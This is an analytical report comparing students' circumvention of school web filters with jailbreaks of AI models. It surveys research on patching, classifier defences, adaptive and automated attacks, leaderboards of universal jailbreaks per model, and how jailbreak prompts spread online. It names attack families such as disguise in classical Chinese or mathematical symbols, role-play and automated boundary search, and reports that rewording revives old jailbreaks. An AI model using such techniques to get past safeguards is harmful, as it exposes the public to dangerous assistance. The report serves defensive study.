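The effect can be large for proxy addresses. According to *Content filtering is facing an existential problem*, an advertisement by the American filter maker Securly, a single proxy server now typically sits behind dozens of throwaway addresses. Suppose that the two new proxies a week in the example are really new addresses for a few servers, with 24 addresses to each server. A filter that recognises the server and blocks every address in front of it faces one new server every twelve weeks. With *t* still at 1.5 weeks, the average number open falls from 3 to 0.125, and the chance that at least one is open falls from 95% to 12%. To do as well by blocking single addresses, a school would need to close each one in about ten and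 a half hours.

Securly says that it blocks whole "domain families" in this way, and that once it identifies a proxy in one district, it immediately blocks that proxy in all its districts. It doesn't say how many families it misses. It warns that when a disguised proxy works, the district's log may show only a visit to an educational site, so proxies that a filter misses could stay open for a long time.

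China's firewall made a change of this kind while researchers were measuring it. In a follow-up lasting about a year, Fifield, Tsai and Zhong (2017) found in *Detecting Censor Detection* that from around October 2016 the firewall blocked new proxies before their public release, which left ordinary users no time to use them. It also began to block whole servers, so one server could no longer supply several new proxies in turn. Each new proxy needed a new server, and *r* fell along with *t*. The broader blocks also cut off other services on the same servers.

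Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a paper from October, worked out when repairs like these eventually close every route. They divide the possible attacks on an AI system into "patch regions", each a family of attacks that one repair can stop. Testing and repair proceed in rounds. The defender is certain to clear every region in the end if the following hold:

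- While a region still contains a working attack, each round has at least some fixed chance of finding one there.
- Finding one leads to a repair that covers the whole region.
- Later updates never undo earlier repairs.

Clearing whole regions of attacks can take far fewer rounds than stopping attacks one at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten regions of 100, and each round turns up one attack at random. If a repair stops only that attack, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives about 7,500 rounds to stop them all, because late in the process nearly every round turns up an attack that the defender has already dealt with. If a repair clears the attack's whole region, the average falls to about 29 rounds. However good the repair is, though, testers must first find the region, and one that they reach in only one round out of a thousand can take a thousand rounds to find.

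If a repair clears its region only half the time, the defender still finishes, but later, as long as the failed attempts do no damage. Losing a repair that had worked is more serious. Fifield and colleagues saw proxies that the firewall had already blocked become reachable again for hours at a time, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training.

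The guarantee also covers only a fixed set of attacks, and changes to a product can make new ones possible. A model that accepts longer inputs, for example, is open to attacks that would not have fitted before. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the set of attacks keeps growing, a defender can eventually stop every particular attack and yet always have another one open. Broad patches reduce the part of *r* that comes from old routes, but new products add new routes. A school that has closed every known route on its laptops gets new ones when it adopts a new learning app. So *r* tends towards the rate at which new products open routes that the existing patches don't cover, which may be low but need not be zero.

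### When both sides get faster

AI can speed up both the search for flaws and their repair. If new workarounds appear twice as often and the defender closes each in half the time, *rt* stays the same and does not reflect either change.

Yun and colleagues show why a steady number of open flaws can be misleading. In their model, a flaw stays open until somebody patches it or first exploits it. When they made new flaws, attacks and repairs all arrive four times as fast, the number of open flaws stayed the same, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because attackers were working four times as fast on the same number of flaws. When only new flaws and attacks sped up, there were 13.23 successful exploits per unit of time.

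Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) reach a more alarming result in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* by modeling attackers who attract other attackers. Each unpatched flaw draws a few attackers independently, and each attacker working on it draws others, as happens when people share a method (a branching process). Each attacker exploits the flaw once and leaves. The defender has to discover the flaw and then patch it, and patches wait in a queue, so the effective patching rate is the rate at which the defender can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the growth rate of the number of attackers is lower than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate.

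Their example doubles the attackers' power to draw others and the defender's speed at discovery and patching.

| | Before | After doubling both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth rate of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

After the doubling, patching is easily fast enough, but discovery is too slow. The number of exploits for an undiscovered flaw grows exponentially at a rate of 0.55, while the chance that the flaw is still undiscovered shrinks at a rate of only 0.50. Flaws rarely stay hidden for a very long time, but those that do accumulate so many exploits that the average number per flaw has no upper limit, even though a typical flaw has a finite number.

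The result depends heavily on which rates the researchers doubled. The net growth rate more than tripled because they held constant the rate at which attackers finish with a flaw and leave. If attackers also finished twice as fast, the net growth rate would be 0.30, below the discovery rate, and the total would stay finite. The total would also stay finite if interest in a flaw faded with time, as in the paper's alternative model. The example is therefore weak evidence that AI will favour attackers. The point about bottlenecks is stronger. A defender who finds out about a flaw too late gains little from patching it faster.

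### Average exposure and a single success

In a school, the harm from games and videos adds up from many small losses of class time. If the school cuts the average number of open workarounds from 3 to 0.29, and lost class time falls in proportion, students lose about a tenth as much as before. The school has then achieved most of its goal, even though a determined student can still get through a quarter of the time.

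An AI company trying to prevent a single catastrophic use has to consider the risk over the whole life of a model. Suppose it faces two new jailbreaks a week and closes each in 50 minutes. The chance that one is open at any given moment is under 1%. Over a year, though, there are 104 jailbreaks, open for about 87 hours in total. If each has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous attacker crucial help before it closes, the chance of at least one success during the year is about 65%. To keep the yearly chance to 1%, the company would have to cut the chance per jailbreak to about one in 10,000.

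Whether faster repair can keep up depends on how long the attacker needs. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical company might argue that its model is safe. The company must keep the expected amount of large-scale harm below a threshold. It updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours against newly found jailbreaks, and it pays people to keep looking for more. If its risk estimate starts rising towards the threshold, it has a limited time to respond, and the paper uses one month as a placeholder for that limit. The paper assumes that the attackers are novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

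Daily repair helps a good deal against an attacker whose project takes two weeks. A jailbreak that lasts a day covers only a small part of the project, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones and may lose an account each time. The company can tolerate some open jailbreaks as long as getting enough help takes more time than attackers are willing to spend. But if the attacker is missing only one step and gets it from a single answer in the first hour, repairing the jailbreak later that day won't stop them.

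The same difficulty limits repair as a deterrent. The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws in advance and on repair after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. In one numerical example, a defender who can pay for faster repair cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 units, compared with a defender who can pay only for discovery. The probability of a break-in is 58% either way. That improvement would help a school but may be worth nothing to the company. Even so, the model probably overstates the value of repair, because it assumes that an attacker gains from every extra hour of access. Someone who needs only one answer does not, so fast repair gives them little reason to hold back.

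## How well repairs to AI safeguards have held

Schools did best against proxies when filter makers blocked a feature shared by all proxies of one kind. Researchers disagree about whether AI companies can do the same with jailbreaks. Since 2024, several groups have measured what range of jailbreaks a repair blocks and how long it lasts.

### Two views of patching

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) compare defending AI models to the long contest between hackers and software makers. They argue that developers patch jailbreaks with "bandaids" that stop the specific attack but may leave many similar ones open.

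The main argument that defenders can't stay ahead is that new attacks take much less work than new defences. Anyone who can write can try out a new jailbreak, and bloggers keep lists of the ones that work, whereas a defence takes research and retraining. Defence is harder still because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream of words, with no firm boundary between them, so it may treat something a user has written as an instruction. One short phrase of this kind overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. Developers also add safety training late, after the model has learned from a huge amount of text, and there are far more possible inputs than that training can cover.

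The closest precedent Williams-King and colleagues discuss is memory errors. Programs written in C and C++ can let an attacker overwrite parts of the computer's memory by sending unexpected input. After decades of research and patching, these errors still account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. The lasting solutions are to use a language that makes such errors impossible or to prove mathematically that a program has none. The researchers predict that attackers will keep winning against AI models until developers find similarly principled designs.

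Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *Rapid Response*, though they start from much the same pessimism. They point out that attackers publicly broke one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release, and that a decade of similar work on image recognition had made little progress. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, rather than rely on a model that resists everything.

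Antivirus software reduces risk through several layers of detection and frequent updates, but it has never guaranteed immunity. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the same approach to protecting language models. It turns reports of new attacks into detection rules and releases the rules without interrupting customers' work.

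Both sides therefore accept that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, but they disagree about how many attacks a single repair can block. If it blocks only the reported attack, the attacker can change a few words to get around it, and the argument about effort holds. If it blocks hundreds of variants, the attacker has to invent a new kind of jailbreak each time, which takes much more work.

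### What a filter can learn from one example

Peng and colleagues tested this with six known kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, a language model was given one successful example and wrote about 1,000 imitations, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input classifier on the imitations and on ordinary harmless queries. Averaged over three models, jailbreaks of the kinds in the classifier's training data succeeded 99.6% less often than before.

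They had also prepared a variant of each kind that the defender never saw, such as the same disguise in a different code. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before, so it had not become stricter about everything.

The same jailbreak examples can produce a broad or a narrow patch, depending on the method of repair. In another version of the experiment, a language model studied the examples and wrote text patterns for the filter to block. These patterns also worked well against the kinds of jailbreak in the examples, cutting their success more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants.

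These results are from 2024, and the test was easier for the defender than real attacks would be. The researchers fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could see what the repaired classifier blocked and try again. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and did not count the time it would take to notice the first one.

### Repairing a filter month after month

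A filter that nobody updates gets worse even if no one targets it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks shared online between February and December 2023 and 19,650 harmless queries from the same months. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own labels for recent queries as the correct answers, without anyone checking them. Over the whole period, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without retraining, when both versions wrongly flagged one harmless query in a thousand. Retraining worked because the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 changed gradually, so each week's new ones were similar enough to the old ones for the detector to label them correctly.

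Completely new kinds of jailbreak could still get past the retrained detector. Piet and colleagues built a second detector to find those by testing whether a suspicious input makes a model answer questions already known to be harmful. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed. The researchers assumed throughout that attackers did not adapt to detection, which is reasonable for people copying jailbreaks from a website but not for a determined attacker.

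The most detailed record of repairs in a live service comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a small classifier for screening the inputs and outputs of its customers' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents took over most of the work of updating the classifier in April 2026. Staff first confirm that a new threat is getting through and supply at least 30 examples. The agents then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, check them, and retrain the classifier. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours.

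From April to June, the agents closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The agents wrote poor examples for it, and staff had to take over. Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats. Three were new kinds of jailbreak, and the other three were subjects the classifier had not learned to block. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed threats and false alarms.

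| Threat, in order of repair | Score before any repairs | Score just before its own repair | Score just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
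| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Each repair worked against many variants of the same kind of jailbreak. The researchers also tested the classifier on jailbreaks recreated from three published papers, which its training had not included. Its scores on these had ranged from 71 to 82, and they rose to between 92 and 97. But a repair for one threat did little against the next. After five repairs, the score for requests disguised in mathematical symbols had risen only from 58 to 69, and the sixth repair raised it to 97. These results support part of each view, because repairs covered variants of a known attack, but the next kind of attack still got through until someone noticed it.

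The repair times run from when staff confirm a threat, so a jailbreak that had worked for a month before anyone noticed would still count as a 16-hour repair.

Ordinary people repairing their own defences by hand did less well. In the online game Tensor Trust, players wrote instructions for an AI model guarding an imaginary bank account and tried to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. Owners who returned within a week of a breach changed their defence 78% of the time. The success rate of attacks similar to the one that had broken in then fell by 24.5 percentage points against that account, relative to other players' accounts, though similar attacks still sometimes worked. The result is a poor guide to what a company can achieve today, because most players could do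 little more than rewrite their instructions and the models were those of 2023.

### A repair at the level of design

Anthropic's two generations of classifiers are a better test of broad patching because the company changed how the safeguard works instead of training it on one attack after another.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of the first generation. In the earlier trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025.

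That version held for five days. In the last two days of the test, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations.

The public trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and repaired any weakness it found. The trial therefore measured how long a fixed defence lasts against several hundred motivated people.

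Many of the successful attempts disguised the request or the answer. Anthropic could have trained its classifiers on each disguise as it appeared, but the number of possible disguises is practically unlimited. These attempts all exploited the same design weakness, which was that neither of the two classifiers saw both the request and the answer.

The exchange classifier that replaced them checks both the request and the answer, including while the model is still writing the answer. If the request explains the disguise, the classifier has that explanation too. If the user has split up a question, the model often has to put the pieces together to answer it, and the classifier can detect this. The new design therefore makes a family of disguises harder to use, including ones nobody has invented yet. The nearest equivalent in schools was the filter that recognised a proxy by how its traffic behaved,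 whatever its address.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had human testers attack the old design and three versions of the new one. A vulnerability counted as serious if one method drew harmful detail from the model on more than five of eight questions.

| | Old design | Exchange classifier | With a cheaper first check | Final version, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
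| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Computing cost (old design = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Real requests refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The result for the final version is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four serious vulnerabilities instead of one. If the two systems were equally strong, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result at least that good. The evidence is firmer for the new design as a whole. Its three versions together had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. (The questions and rewards changed between rounds of testing,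 so the comparison is not exact.)

Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find. Testers found four that worked on all eight questions against the old design, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The final version needs over 96% less computing power than the old classifiers, but the gain in security is much less clear. Refusal rates are harder to compare. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first classifiers had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for these tests, it refused only 0.073% of real requests. Much of the improvement since 2025 must therefore have come from better training and tuning, not from the change of design.

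Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,700 hours. Nobody in the reward program found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the program later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version's result therefore shows that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but one may still exist.

Until recently, defenders had another reason for optimism, because disguising a request often made the answer worse. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find disguises that did less damage. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggests they were right to worry. It uses 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers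 of deployed safeguards.

### When the attacker adapts

Researchers often test new jailbreaks on a model without a filter, which makes the jailbreaks look more dangerous than they would be in a real service. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published at the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026, tested ten published attacks with filters in place, on seven models from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. Most of the six filters tested checked both the request and the answer.

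At least one filter could detect nearly every attack. One attack succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o without a filter, but only 2% of its attempts went undetected when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acted as the filter. No attack on GPT-4o did better than 4% with o3 as the filter. Llama Guard, a much faster filter, let through 3% to 48% of attempts, depending on the attack.

Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The filter Prompt Guard caught almost every attack but also flagged all the harmless requests, so its detection rate means very little. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless requests, and o3 flagged 14%.

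Most of these attacks were designed to get past a model's refusal training, not a filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those in which a fixed set of known attacks had failed completely.

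A good score on a fixed set of known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of security, and this applies to Xin and colleagues' results too. But Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several. Nobody repaired the defences during the attacks either. Their results are strong evidence against defences that stay the same, but don't show how well a defence that keeps changing would do.

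In *Self-Evolving Defense* (September 2026), Le, Gondi and colleagues tested a safeguard that changes after each successful attack. The system writes a general rule about what went wrong and gives the model the relevant rules when similar requests arrive. They tested it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, against two attack programs that rewrite their prompts in response to the model's answers.

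| Defence | Success of first attack program | Success of second attack program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed) | 40% | 98% |
| SafeHarbor (fixed) | 35% | 93% |
| Le and colleagues' system (learns from failures) | 8% | 18% |

Learning made much less difference with models that were already harder to attack. On Kimi K3, the first program succeeded 28% of the time with no defence, 14% with the better of the same two fixed defences and 11% with the one that learned. The researchers also scored the system against the same attack program it had learned from so, as with Sangfor's repairs, it might not stop a different kind of attack. Still, this is direct evidence that repair can limit an attacker who keeps adapting, which Rapid Response had only suggested.

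### How four leading models compared in July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the gap between companies was larger than most differences between methods. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random mixtures and 500 chosen by experts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested these mixtures on four models, using requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They called a mixture universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

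| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random mixtures | Among 500 expert mixtures | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests. So both companies' safeguards held across successive models against widely known techniques and new combinations of them. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that attackers would keep winning, at least if winning means breaking the best-defended models with familiar methods.

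The results for the other two models, Gemini and Grok, fit that prediction much better. The testers expected companies to have patched the exact prompts in circulation, so they rewrote most of the techniques, and the underlying techniques still worked against both models. Grok also had a repair that covered one subject and not others. The experts' mixtures included ten universal jailbreaks about biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

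Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model's answers to find a weakness, so the zeros for Claude and GPT do not show how well those models would resist such attacks.

### Central repair and automated attack

An AI company that hosts its own model can deliver repairs faster than makers of school web filters could. When a filter maker added a proxy to its database around 2012, most schools took three or four days to update their copies. The AI company can change the safeguard once for all its users, so a jailbreak found one morning could stop working for all of them by the next day.

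The company can also read what passes through its service. A VPN hides a student's traffic from the school's network, but a jailbreak and the model's answer both have to pass through the company's own computers. Even if the text is disguised, the company can keep it and study it later. It can also check that new repairs haven't undone old ones. Sangfor retrains its classifier on examples of all earlier threats and does not release a new version if its score on any of them has dropped by more than five points.

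Attackers can automate their search for workarounds, an advantage that students lacked. A student might try a few dozen proxies in an afternoon, while a program can send a model hundreds of thousands of queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated search got past the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI were using in November 2025. Getting past each company's classifiers cost a few hundred dollars. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had spent months developing the method. The search also triggered the classifiers many times, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned, but the researchers' accounts were exempt from bans.

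A company may therefore have a better chance of catching the search for a jailbreak than of blocking the jailbreak itself. It has to look at many queries together, since a single one may reveal very little. One proposed method groups similar queries so that a long series of attempts stands out. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026) shows that attackers can get around this grouping, at least in the version the researchers built for their tests.

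## How workarounds spread from a few finders to many users

Most people who use a jailbreak copy one that somebody else found, as students do with proxies. Finding a workaround can take skill or a lot of spare time, but using one may take less than a minute.

The pupils the BBC interviewed in 2010 could use web proxies with very little knowledge, because all they needed was an address from a friend. Each knew several proxies, yet they were surprised to learn that a proxy's owner could record what they typed. For the same report, the security company Symantec scanned some free proxies and found one whose software would let criminals back into the user's computer.

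If ten students in a school of 1,000 can find a working proxy and keep it to themselves, only those ten get past the filter. If they share it freely, up to 1,000 do. With one finder instead of ten, new proxies would appear less often, but each could still reach every student.

The speed of sharing matters too. If everyone who knows of a proxy tells one more student each day, 8 students know after three days, 32 after five and about 1,000 after ten. Real growth would slow towards the end, when most friends already know. At that rate, a filter maker that blocks the proxy on the third day keeps it from nearly the whole school. The same block comes too late if the finder posts the address where every student can see it.

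### From word of mouth to shared documents

At first, students mostly learned workarounds from one another. A product manager at the filter maker SmoothWall told Kobie that "you just need one kid that's good at IT" and the knowledge then "spreads like wildfire". The manager had a commercial interest in saying so, but pupils in the BBC's report gave a similar account of sharing proxies.

Students also outnumbered network administrators. Huck (2006), a network administrator, complained in *MySpace article featuring yours truly*, a message to a mailing list for school technology staff, that students had far more free time to look for proxies than Huck had to track them down. Huck first tried to catch individual students, but gave up and blocked the word "proxy" altogether. A student who spends a lunch break searching and finds nothing has lost little, and only one of several hundred has to succeed.

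Some workarounds were programs rather than websites, and students shared them on USB sticks. One common program was only about 100 kilobytes, according to ITPro. A school's network filter can't detect a file shared this way, but the method is slow because two students have to meet for each copy.

Public lists, search engines and videos let students find workarounds without needing a friend who knew one. ITPro reported that a search for ways to unblock MySpace returned almost a million results, including more than 70 videos with step-by-step instructions. Social media could also spread a method between schools, as the head of the Los Angeles school police feared when students unlocked their iPads in 2013.

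Workarounds were easiest for schools to notice when they were shared publicly. Some administrators told SmoothWall that the ten most visited sites in their logs were all proxies. Filter makers could also read the public lists that students used.

More recently, some of the sharing has moved out of their sight. PSBA, the Welsh public sector's network, warns that students often get proxy tools through private, invitation-only groups, frequently using Google Docs. It gives no figures, and it makes the warning while recommending SmoothWall's filter. But the document of unblocked games that The Hechinger Report found in the United States shows that students there have access to similar lists.

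Schools can't easily block Google Docs, because students use it for their work. People evading national censorship have benefited from the same difficulty. *Collateral Freedom*, a survey of people who got past China's controls, found that respondents relied more on widely used commercial services than on special anti-censorship tools. The Chinese government had at times let VPN traffic through because businesses needed it.

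The comparison is limited because those commercial services carried the forbidden traffic itself, while a shared document usually contains only a list of addresses. A school that can't block the document can still block every site on the list if someone shows it the list.

### Why simple tools get the most users

The best figures on which workarounds people choose come from research on national censorship. The *2010 Circumvention Tool Usage Report* (Roberts, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2010) compared the tools people used to get past government filters. The press had focused mostly on a few sophisticated tools designed to resist blocking, such as Tor.

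Most users had chosen simpler tools. Harvard's Berkman Center, which ran the study, found that of the 11 tools with at least 250,000 users a month, seven were simple web proxies of the kind that students used, three were blocking-resistant tools and one was a VPN service. People in countries with heavy filtering overwhelmingly searched for general terms such as "proxy", and the results led them to simple proxies or lists of them. A tool's success therefore depended heavily on whether beginners would come across it, even if a better one existed.

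Although these tools were easy to use, most people did not use them. The researchers estimated that no more than 3% of internet users in these countries used any such tool, and probably far fewer. This is a rough estimate, based on a survey of 134 respondents and data from two Google services, according to The Journalist's Resource. But even if the true share were several times higher, most people behind a national filter would not have been bypassing it.

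People with a strong reason to get through used workarounds far more often. *International Bloggers and Internet Control*, a Berkman Center survey of bloggers interested in politics and international affairs, found that 79% of respondents in heavily filtering countries used circumvention tools at least occasionally. Bloggers probably know more about the internet than the average user, so motive may not explain the whole gap between 3% and 79%. But a simple proxy takes only a few seconds to use, so lack of skill can't explain much of the gap.

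The BBC's classroom, where every pupil had heard of proxies, may likewise have contained far fewer who used them.

### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023

Jailbreaks went through several of the same stages much faster. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed them from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. Their project, JailbreakHub, collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, prompt-sharing websites and servers on Discord, a chat service where people join groups through invitation links. Users of these sources had marked 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

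The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. But 28 accounts (3.5%) kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine each, or about 250 prompts in all, nearly a fifth of the total. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its user quickly adapted the methods to newer models.

The audience was much larger than the group of contributors. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, but the 225 jailbreaks the researchers collected there came from 183 accounts, or one for every 74 members. This is not an exact ratio of users to finders, because some members may never have tried a jailbreak and some contributors may only have copied a prompt from elsewhere.

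Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", or groups of prompts with similar wording. They measured how many characters would have to change to turn each prompt into every other, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. About nine in ten communities were small and soon disappeared.

| Average for each cluster | Fewer than nine jailbreaks | Larger clusters |
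|---|---|---|
| Sources where it appeared | 2 | 7 |
| Accounts that shared it | 2 | 24 |
| Time in circulation | 42 days | 208 days |

The researchers suggest that effective jailbreaks spread further because people pass on what works, but their tests support this only weakly. They tried jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, using 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. Prompts from the 11 largest clusters got answers 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample of 129 less popular ones. Sixteen of the less popular prompts worked more than 95% of the time, and a defender who watched only the most popular jailbreaks would have missed them.

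The jailbreaks had less effect than these success rates suggest, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. Many of the questions were about politics, law or money, subjects on which it seldom refused. The effect was clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the average jailbreak raised the share answered from 5% to 52%.

Five of the jailbreaks succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. These prompts probably worked for months, although a prompt can stay on a website long after it stops working. The average success rate of prompts from the largest clusters was 69% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67% on the June version. It fell to 10% only with the November version, apparently because OpenAI had added a new safeguard.

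Even then, making an old jailbreak work again took little skill. Simple rewording, most of it automatic, raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, and the researchers usually needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on a prompt's original result. In 2023, then, some people who couldn't have invented a jailbreak could still repair one, which placed them between the finders and the users.

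### From copying a prompt to using a service

Most new types of jailbreak in JailbreakHub's data appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September more than 75% came from websites.

Websites helped people choose a jailbreak as well as find one. On the site whose archived pages Piet and colleagues used for their detector, visitors voted for the jailbreaks that worked, and the most popular appeared at the top, so a newcomer could benefit from hundreds of other people's attempts. Some sites offered a jailbreak and a model together, so users had nothing to copy. Similarly, some games sites advertise a built-in proxy, so students don't have to find one separately.

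For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's models to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. Many of the jailbreaks users typed were exact copies of prompts circulating online.

The seven most prominent copied prompts appeared 9,845 times in the records. About half of these uses led to an answer that an automatic filter flagged as toxic, which the researchers counted as success. At most 1,297 of roughly 205,000 visitors (counted by internet address), or 0.6%, used any of the seven, though this leaves out people who used other jailbreaks. As with censorship, only a small share of the people who could have copied the method used it.

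The best-known prompt had the most users, 531, and the lowest success rate, 16%. Publicity may have helped OpenAI block it while newcomers kept copying it. But the measure may also understate its success, because people used the prompt for many purposes and a filter for toxic language would miss some harmful answers.

Copying a public prompt is much less useful against the best-defended models of 2026, which withstood even FAR.AI's new combinations of public techniques. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that between July 2025 and July 2026, attackers were moving from fixed prompts, which had often failed, to more elaborate methods. As jailbreaks get harder to find, more people who want one have to depend on the few who can produce one, which gives those few an opportunity to sell it.

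### Curiosity, access and crime

Many of the early finders had no plan to use what they found. *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people between December 2022 and January 2023 about their attempts to make AI models misbehave. The participants included software engineers, artists and someone who had worked on a cannabis farm. They spoke of curiosity, ethical concern and play, and some spent hours trying one prompt after another. None said they wanted to harm anyone, and many thought they were doing a public service by finding weaknesses before criminals did.

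People who found jailbreaks rarely worked alone. They shared prompts on Twitter, Reddit and Discord and built on one another's discoveries. One participant worried that sharing directed people's effort towards whichever failures caused the most outrage. This worry and the voting on jailbreak websites suggest that attention was part of the reward, though neither shows how many people wanted status. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), enthusiasts compared jailbreaking to a game.

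Inie told Dolan that anyone with a computer and a good command of written language could break any of these models. That was fair for the models of early 2023, but the leading ones are now much harder to break. The interviews are also a poor guide to how common bad intentions are, because the researchers defined the activity as non-malicious and a criminal has little reason to volunteer.

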